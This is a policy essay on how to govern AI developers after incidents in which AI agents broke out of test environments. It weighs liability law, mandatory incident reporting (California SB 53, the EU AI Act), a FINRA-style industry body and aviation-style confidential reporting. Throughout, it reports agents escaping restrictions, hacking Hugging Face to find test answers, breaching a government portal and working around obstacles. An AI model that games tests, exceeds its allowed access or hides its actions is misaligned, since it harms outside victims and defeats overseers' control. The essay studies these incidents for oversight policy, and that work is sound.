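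Those present described the accord differently. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of advanced AI, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text is compatible with either view, since it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time but commits the companies to the steps either way. Amodei's signature is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thinks self-policing is enough.

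On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A checking team exists to give such warnings, but the second layer will add something only if the team can delay a test that executives want to run.

### Old standards and new failures

Thallam (2026) supports Huang's view that the incidents were engineering failures in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare. The article starts with a rumor, which went around Congress in the spring, that Anthropic's warnings about the hacking ability of its Mythos model were really marketing. Thallam does not try to settle this. An engineer may sincerely believe that a new model is dangerous, and nobody can prove or refute the claim in advance. Thallam thinks the answer turned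 out not to matter, because the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people testing them. In Thallam's account, cybersecurity standards that were already years old would have prevented the failures.

Such standards do exist. For more than a decade, the NIST catalog of security controls has included a rule that networks should block all traffic by default and allow only what someone has specifically approved. Under this rule, a test stays off the internet unless an engineer deliberately connects it, so no one has to remember to disconnect it. Thallam's explanation therefore fits Anthropic's four hacking cases well.

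It fits the other cases less well. OpenAI's agents escaped restrictions that better isolation might have kept in place, but they also chose to break into another company to look for test answers. In the visa case, the model didn't escape from anything. Anthropic attributed the model's behavior to a habit of working around obstacles, which network standards don't cover. Long-standing security practice therefore addresses much of what Huang calls containment, but little of alignment.

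If Thallam is right about containment, the case for self-policing is harder to make. These companies employ excellent security engineers and had every incentive that Huang describes, yet they missed a precaution that was already in the manual. Outside inspectors are fairly good at catching that kind of lapse because they can work from a checklist, and a rule requiring the precaution would not have gone out of date. There would be more reason to defer to the companies' expertise if nobody had known how to prevent the failures, since a regulator could hardly have done better. Thallam concludes that Congress could plausibly set up a system of incident reporting.

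### How far existing law reaches

Huang's case depends on the threat of liability. "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein. The laws he has in mind were written for human wrongdoers and products on sale, and an agent that misbehaves during a test doesn't fit either description very well.

The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or knowingly send it harmful code. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, so they would have to prove that someone at the developer intended it to enter another party's system. Engineers who believed their test was offline had no such intent. The case would be stronger against managers who kept running a test after learning that it sent agents into other people's computers. This gives companies a perverse incentive to investigate less, because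 a thorough root-cause analysis would record what managers knew.

Victims can sue under the same statute, but they too must show that someone violated it. Congress barred claims under it for negligent software design.

Ordinary negligence law, which in the United States is mostly state law, is more promising. The victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, but need not prove intent. Thallam's old standards would be useful evidence, since a company that ignored a well-known precaution will struggle to argue that its conduct was reasonable. But the victim also needs a loss that a court will compensate, and US courts often refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial losses. The State Department lost little from the 20 forms, which it never processed, and a near miss harms nobody. Product liability may not help, because it generally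 covers products that a company sells or distributes, not unreleased models in internal tests.

Consumer protection law, by contrast, lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safeguards. This may give the accord more force than its text suggests, because a company that tells its customers about independent audits and then skips them could face a deception case. The FTC has less basis for a case against a company that promises little. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

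Officials have begun to try these tools. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. On November 16 California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, Huang will have a strong example of existing law handling a new kind of failure. A loss on the ground that no existing duty covers internal tests would show lawmakers what the law lacks. A final ruling could take years, and developers will release many models in the meantime.

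Existing law can also discourage caution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. Huang was unsympathetic, telling Klein he had never before heard of company heads seeking exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules so they could slow down. But under the accord he signed, the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, and the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to keep any talk of delay out of those meetings.

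Economist Steven Shavell's 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, sets out a general way to choose between lawsuits and regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it saves the cost of supervising every company when only a few cause harm. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or would probably escape being sued. AI developers understand their systems better than any agency does, which supports Huang's position.

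Whether one believes a developer could pay for the harm it causes depends on how large a disaster one thinks possible. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. To support his estimate, Huang cites failed predictions, such as the one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. These failures are good grounds for distrusting confident forecasts about AI, including his own. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a harm that would bankrupt the company many times over, so anyone who takes such harms seriously has to look for measures that work before the harm occurs.

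Whether a developer can be sued over an incident depends on whether outsiders find out about it. California could sue over the Hugging Face break-in because it was public and OpenAI had disclosed its part in July. If a developer keeps an incident to itself and the victim never traces the intruder, nobody can enforce any law against the developer.

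## The case for reporting and investigation required by law

Lawsuits and fines depend on outsiders learning of an incident, so supporters of external regulation want the law to specify which failures a developer must report and who investigates the serious ones.

### What self-investigation leaves to the company

A company that investigates itself decides how far to trace the causes of an incident. Suppose it finds that a test meant to run offline was connected to the internet. Its investigators could stop at the engineer who set up the test, at the lack of an automatic check, or at the executive who put off building one. All three may be causes, but the last is the most embarrassing, and outsiders who can't see the records won't know if the company leaves it out.

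OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, in July 2026, left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that it left open how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents toward cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The difficulty of the escape matters because an escape from a weak environment calls for better engineering, while an escape from a strong one is a warning about the models. OpenAI later published a technical report and let the evaluator METR investigate. GovAI finds that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

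The company also chooses when to disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The root-cause analysis delayed the warning, and a legal deadline would have required OpenAI to send the warning before finishing the analysis.

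Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says little. If every developer has to report the same kinds of events, a report no longer singles out the company that files it.

A standard economic argument for requiring investigations is that some of the harm from incidents falls on people outside the company. Suppose an inquiry would cost a developer $2 million, save it $1 million in future trouble and save other people $10 million. The inquiry is worth making, but a company that counts only its own costs and benefits will skip it. Liability corrects this only when the victim can trace the agent and recover the loss in court.

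Other developers are also worse off when a company doesn't share what it learns from its incidents. McGregor wrote in the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database that companies repeat the same mistakes because they have no collective memory of past failures. In 2026, for example, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July if Anthropic had noticed its January break-in at the time and been required to share what it learned.

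### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara points out that several jurisdictions already require incident reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from the developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Kara recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the EU.

The first two would widen the duty to report. Kara would include near misses, which can expose a fault before it hurts anyone, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most current rules focus on products that customers already use. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is too late because developers are likely to be the first users of their own best models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do.

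The near-miss recommendation needs a careful definition of "near miss" to work. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts flagged millions of possible leads but found no new case as severe as the four it already knew about. An agency that received all such leads would spend its time sorting them.

Kara's third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, because the company has an interest in the result. The fourth is more reliable attribution, meaning ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned that the agent belonged to OpenAI only when OpenAI said so five days later. If a developer were less forthcoming, the victim might never find out whom to ask for the logs. A digital identifier that links an agent's traffic to its operator could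 help, though a criminal, or an agent trying to hide, could remove it.

Fifth, Kara recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve, since routine deletion can destroy evidence. The sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbors, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, regulators would check that they had carried out the plan, and the rest of the industry would receive the lessons. Without this step, the same failures could keep happening even if an agency documented them well.

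### Investigation by a government agency

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a larger government role than Kara does. A US agency would conduct its own root-cause analysis of an incident and could order developers to change their practices. Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, limits the proposal to extreme threats, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system.

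Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not threaten national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no hacking experience attack critical infrastructure. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the document. If someone used the model to help attack an electrical substation, that claim would look false and the developer would have to report the incident.

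Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's, which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. An engineer on call at night may have no idea whether a strange event could plausibly damage a water treatment plant, but can more easily check the event against a list of written claims.

The developer would have to notify the agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response, for example with electricity companies. Afterward, the agency could demand documents and access to the model to find out why the incident happened. It could then require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to make the changes it recommends, which an internal investigation cannot do.

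Ortega borrows these powers from the regulation of other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to report failures of safety equipment even if nothing else goes wrong. In 2024 a Connecticut plant reported that its secondary containment, a barrier against radiation leaks, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every plant.

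The proposal has gaps, some of which Ortega acknowledges. Developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The paper does not settle how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to break-ins by unreleased models during internal tests, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. The causes of a model's behavior are also harder to establish than those of a failed valve, and if the agency got the cause wrong, it could impose the wrong fix on every developer at once.

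David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also cited nuclear power as a model when he left the company in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his resignation essay, published in The Atlantic. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Nuclear plants use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but other people do.

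Root-cause analysis is a disciplined form of trial and error that starts with a failure, which makes it questionable as a main line of defense. OpenAI could learn from the overly flattering version of GPT-4o because it could withdraw the model within days. An organization whose first serious failure might be a disaster has to find the faults in advance.

A company could in principle adopt nuclear-style discipline without any new law. But Robinson described smart, hardworking colleagues who fall short of the necessary care as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", which suggests that good intentions are not enough. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. That same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. The decision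 is evidence that internal controls can stop a launch, though Robinson's complaint also covered what happens inside the company before one.

### What the law requires now

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an agent's break-in, according to Fischer and Presta, so American companies mainly have to follow state laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. CalMatters (2025) adds that the law protects employees who report dangers, so the state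 might hear about an incident that managers would prefer to hide.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and the French developer Mistral (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

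Signatories agree to include in their reports a root-cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

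| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
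| First deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Main contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Chain of events, root-cause analysis and corrective measures |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

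For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $600 million, which is 600 times the most California can fine it for one violation. The publicity from a California penalty may matter to the company, but the fine itself is too small to change a decision about a major product.

None of the three state laws requires an incident report to include a root-cause analysis. The EU code does, but the developer writes the analysis. European law requires a company to investigate and report, and lets the AI Office decide whether to conduct an independent review. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it.

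### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the rules

California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Three of the law's four reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in injured nobody.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena consider whether the OpenAI incident meets each of its conditions. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions to steal test answers, which might count as deception, but the first public accounts did not establish whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The law also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and not, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, to provoke an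 attack on a real company. The incident must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to satisfy. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to answer difficult questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose failures of safety and security. The break-in fits all of these descriptions. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois would have made no difference, because no deadline applies to an incident outside the definition.

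The European rules did better, though partly by luck. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, and note that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

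OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These topics suggest what the Commission found missing from the voluntary documents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in all, some about copyright.

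This is the best practical evidence for the legal approach so far. In a voluntary inquiry, investigators get only what the company chooses to hand over, but the AI Office could read the documents, find them inadequate and insist on more. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the office can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. It had no such power before August 2026, and the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

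The investigation may also show how little the Act covers. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say the exemption covers the tests at issue. If they are right, the Act doesn't apply at the stage of development where the summer's best-known break-ins happened. The Act also doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, which has already caused trouble in another case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, which officials call "RubyGems" after a library of shared software. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

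GovAI identifies two further gaps in the European rules. The rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, and they do not require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, so a company can comply fully while telling only the regulator what it learned.

### Objections and replies

Reports take time to write, and they fall due when engineers are busy containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a simple notice first and a full report after the incident is over. Less urgent details would go in periodic reports. California also exempts small companies from its rules by setting high thresholds for computing power and revenue, which answers Huang's worry about startups.

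Those thresholds could miss dangerous agents built on smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that training compute is a poor measure of an agent's danger, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where someone uses it. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers of open models often cannot see what users do with them, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every kind of company involved in deploying an agent. That would catch more incidents but bring back the burden on small companies. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short form from small operators and a full investigation from large developers.

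Critics also worry that companies will meet the letter of the law without disclosing anything useful. A lawyer can write a "short and plain statement" that satisfies SB 53 but from which nobody learns anything. Arnold and Llerena describe a worse possibility, that companies will have a reason to do poor risk assessments or none at all if an assessment triggers a duty to report but the law sets no minimum standard for it. Matias and Zhang add that there are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents or analyzing them afterward. The remedy is to specify what assessments and reports must contain, and to let the agency ask follow-up questions, as the AI Office did.

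Fear of blame may also make reports less candid. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating, as act legal notes, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassurance is useful but doesn't remove the fear of lawsuits, which Kara's safe harbors are meant to reduce.

Incident reports can contain trade secrets or instructions for repeating an attack. California exempts them from its public records law, and officials must weigh these risks before sharing a report with other parts of government, according to the codified text on CounselStack. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of many reports. But another developer may need the technical details within days, and a yearly summary will not contain them. Arnold and Llerena criticize some states for restricting what officials can share from assessments of internal models,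 since the federal government may need that information most. A confidential channel to other developers' security teams would share lessons from incidents sooner than a yearly summary and protect secrets better than publication.

Slow and understaffed agencies are the most serious practical concern. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, examined a proposal for mandatory testing of models before release by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. In one of Ortega's own nuclear examples, the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had a devastating fire in 1975, but the NRC's new fire rules did not come until 1980. An AI developer may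 replace its leading model many times in five years.

A duty to report after an incident is less vulnerable to delay than a test before release, because no product has to wait for the agency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, the month it received them, and Fortune (2026) reports that the EU is expanding the office. More staff alone will not guarantee enforcement, though. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate competition law, Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs, and a large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response.

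## The case for self-regulation under outside supervision

Supporters of supervised self-regulation want an industry body, overseen by government, to set minimum standards for AI developers, inspect their work and punish violations. Developers would still investigate and repair their own systems. The arrangement is meant to address both the difficulty public agencies have in hiring people who understand the most advanced AI models and the difficulty a self-policing developer has in keeping a costly rule that its competitors ignore.

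Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposed modeling this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. By August, supporters of the idea included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

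### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities in the United States. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

FINRA writes the rules that govern brokers' daily conduct, and the SEC can reject, add to or delete from them. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

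FINRA's staff also examine firms and investigate suspected violations. If they find that a broker has cheated customers, FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay the customers and bar the broker from the industry for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. If FINRA fails to act, the SEC can bring its own case.

Because FINRA's rules bind every firm, a broker that follows them doesn't lose business to a rival that ignores them. Congress wrote the arrangement into law, so competitors can also agree on standards through FINRA without violating antitrust law.

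### What would carry over to AI developers

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) presents a more detailed plan, which would require membership for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 calculations, close to California's threshold. The government supervisor would control the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. The plan would build the supervisor from CAISI, the government's AI evaluation center.

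Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. New independent directors would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas had first suggested charging developers fees and giving each of them a board seat. The later plan gives any single developer less influence over the body's budget and decisions.

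Industry money would also pay for expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress pays civil servants.

Examiners would check how developers train and monitor their models, including models that only employees use. If the industry body neglected a problem, the supervisor could ask it to write a rule by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the response was inadequate.

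FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen. A small membership makes it easier to watch each company closely, and Thomas notes that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide more easily among thousands of brokers. But it also makes the harshest penalties less credible. Customers of a banned brokerage can move to another, whereas suspending a leading AI developer's main model could disrupt millions of users and many other businesses. The body would therefore need penalties it could actually use, such as extra testing or a temporary ban on one type of experiment.

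### How pilots report their mistakes

Examiners look for violations, which gives companies little reason to volunteer their mistakes. Aviation has a separate system for that.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed poor information sharing.

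The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA time-stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter, returns it as a receipt, and normally keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details before sharing the lessons with the industry and its regulator, the FAA. The FAA promises not to seek the reporter's identity or use the report to punish anyone. NASA bars its analysts from holding jobs at the FAA or an airline.

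The immunity is limited. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA, but a controller has already told the FAA. The FAA can use the controller's information to investigate and record a violation. It will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license, however, if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
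- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports, which they credit to its protections and the FAA's early effort to involve the industry in the design. A railroad version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 US railroads, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is therefore not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

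Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Anonymity would also be difficult. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies could have written a report about a very large training run, and their rivals might guess which one did. The protections would also have to be different, because ASRS shields individuals from a regulator, while the main fears in AI are of lawsuits, for companies, and of the employer, for employees.

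### Candor or accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices in designing an incident reporting system for AI. The most important is whether its purpose is to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Few systems do both well, because people are less willing to volunteer mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

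A government could run two systems instead. The table applies the seven choices to one possible pair.

| Choice | System for learning | System for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent similar failures | Make companies answer for serious failures |
| Who reports and who receives | Employees, developers and users report to an agency that cannot punish them | Developers report to a regulator |
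| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, with a restricted channel for security flaws that attackers could exploit | Serious cases of any type that the law defines |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Serious incidents |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, with penalties for silence |
| Anonymity | Confidential or anonymous | The regulator knows the company's name |
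| What happens next | The agency shares lessons without names | The regulator investigates and can order corrective action |

Both systems have some evidence behind them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. As for accountability, a 2023 study found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the decryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a further benefit, so the wording of a reporting duty can matter a great deal.

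*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar division, in which reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser harms. The hard cases for AI are control incidents that injure nobody. The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the mandatory system because it had a victim and other developers needed a prompt warning.

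Under Thomas's plan, developers might hesitate to confide in CAISI's evaluators if they became part of the supervisor. Thomas would leave the center's standards work at NIST, which does not regulate companies and could receive reports as NASA does for the FAA. But NIST and the new supervisor would both belong to the Commerce Department, so they would be less separate than NASA and the FAA.

### Designing a safe harbor

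ASRS offers a starting point for an AI safe harbor, but some of its conditions would need to change. The first is the requirement that a violation be inadvertent. For an AI incident, this should depend on what the company's managers knew, not what the agent appeared to intend. A developer that discovers an open connection and closes it would qualify, but one that knowingly keeps sending agents into other people's computers would not.

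Requiring a five-year clean record would be too strict for a company that runs millions of tests. A better condition would be that the company completed the corrective actions it promised after its last report. The ASRS deadline is worth copying because it can start when the reporter *should* have known of the problem, so a developer could not extend its protection by neglecting to monitor its agents.

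Lawmakers would also have to decide what courts can see. They could keep the report out of court while letting victims obtain the original logs and sue over the damage. Congress took this approach in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The company could then write frankly about causes and still be liable for harm. An antitrust exemption for sharing safety lessons, but not prices or business plans, would remove another legal risk.

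### What an independent auditor would need

The White House accord's third layer calls for an external auditor or evaluator. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have agreed to hire one by December 31, 2026. Their minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later, and the audits have no completion date. An auditor could start work before the company has settled the standards it must meet.

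Labs may be tempted to let the auditor help write their controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively, and points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter qualifications, but the concern is reasonable.

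To find a fault like Anthropic's open connection, auditors would first need access to the test environment and the original logs, and the authority to choose which tests to inspect. If managers chose the tests, auditors might see only the best-run ones.

AI auditors would also need some financial independence from their clients. US law bars financial auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and puts a committee of the board, not management, in charge of hiring them. The board committees in the accord's fourth layer could likewise hire the AI auditors. The industry body could protect auditors' independence more strongly by assigning them and paying them from its own budget, so that they would not lose the next contract over a critical report.

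Finally, auditors need the power to publish their findings. Desai wants their reports to state what they examined, what they left out and any important problems they found. Auditors could withhold details that would help an attacker until the company had fixed the flaw. Listed US companies must disclose when their financial auditor leaves and whether the two had disagreed. A similar rule would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace an AI auditor who had criticized it.

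The accord guarantees none of these conditions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" and said that day that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

### Objections from both sides

People who favor direct regulation worry that the largest developers will control the body that is supposed to oversee them. The Nasdaq stock market gives them a good example. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing the market, but outside economists discovered in 1994 that dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins high. The SEC then required more public representation on the predecessor's governing board. Thomas cites such reforms as lessons for an AI body, along with strong protection for whistleblowers. These would help, but the episode also suggests that outsiders need enough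 data to check the body's work.

Large developers might also write rules that keep out new competitors. Thomas replies that compliance would add little to the billions of dollars it already costs to train a leading model, but this doesn't address rules that cause delay. A mandatory three-month test could hurt a newcomer that is running out of money far more than it would hurt Google. The supervisor would have to look for such effects before approving a rule, and public comment would let newcomers point them out.

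Opponents of regulation worry, conversely, that the government will gradually take over. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, describes how the SEC came to determine more of the financial industry's rules and review more of its decisions. The institute concedes that some of this was justified because the industry bodies can fine firms and exclude them from the market.

The Constitution also limits how independent the body could be, since US courts do not let a private organization make binding rules without government approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might similarly need its supervisor's approval before banning a developer, which would slow its response in an emergency.

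Inspections and required tests would slow developers somewhat even without an emergency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) nevertheless supports the FINRA model because ordinary federal rulemaking is even slower. The newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Thomas adds that developers already face sudden government intervention. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and officials lifted them only after informal negotiations. A company might reasonably prefer a slower but predictable process.

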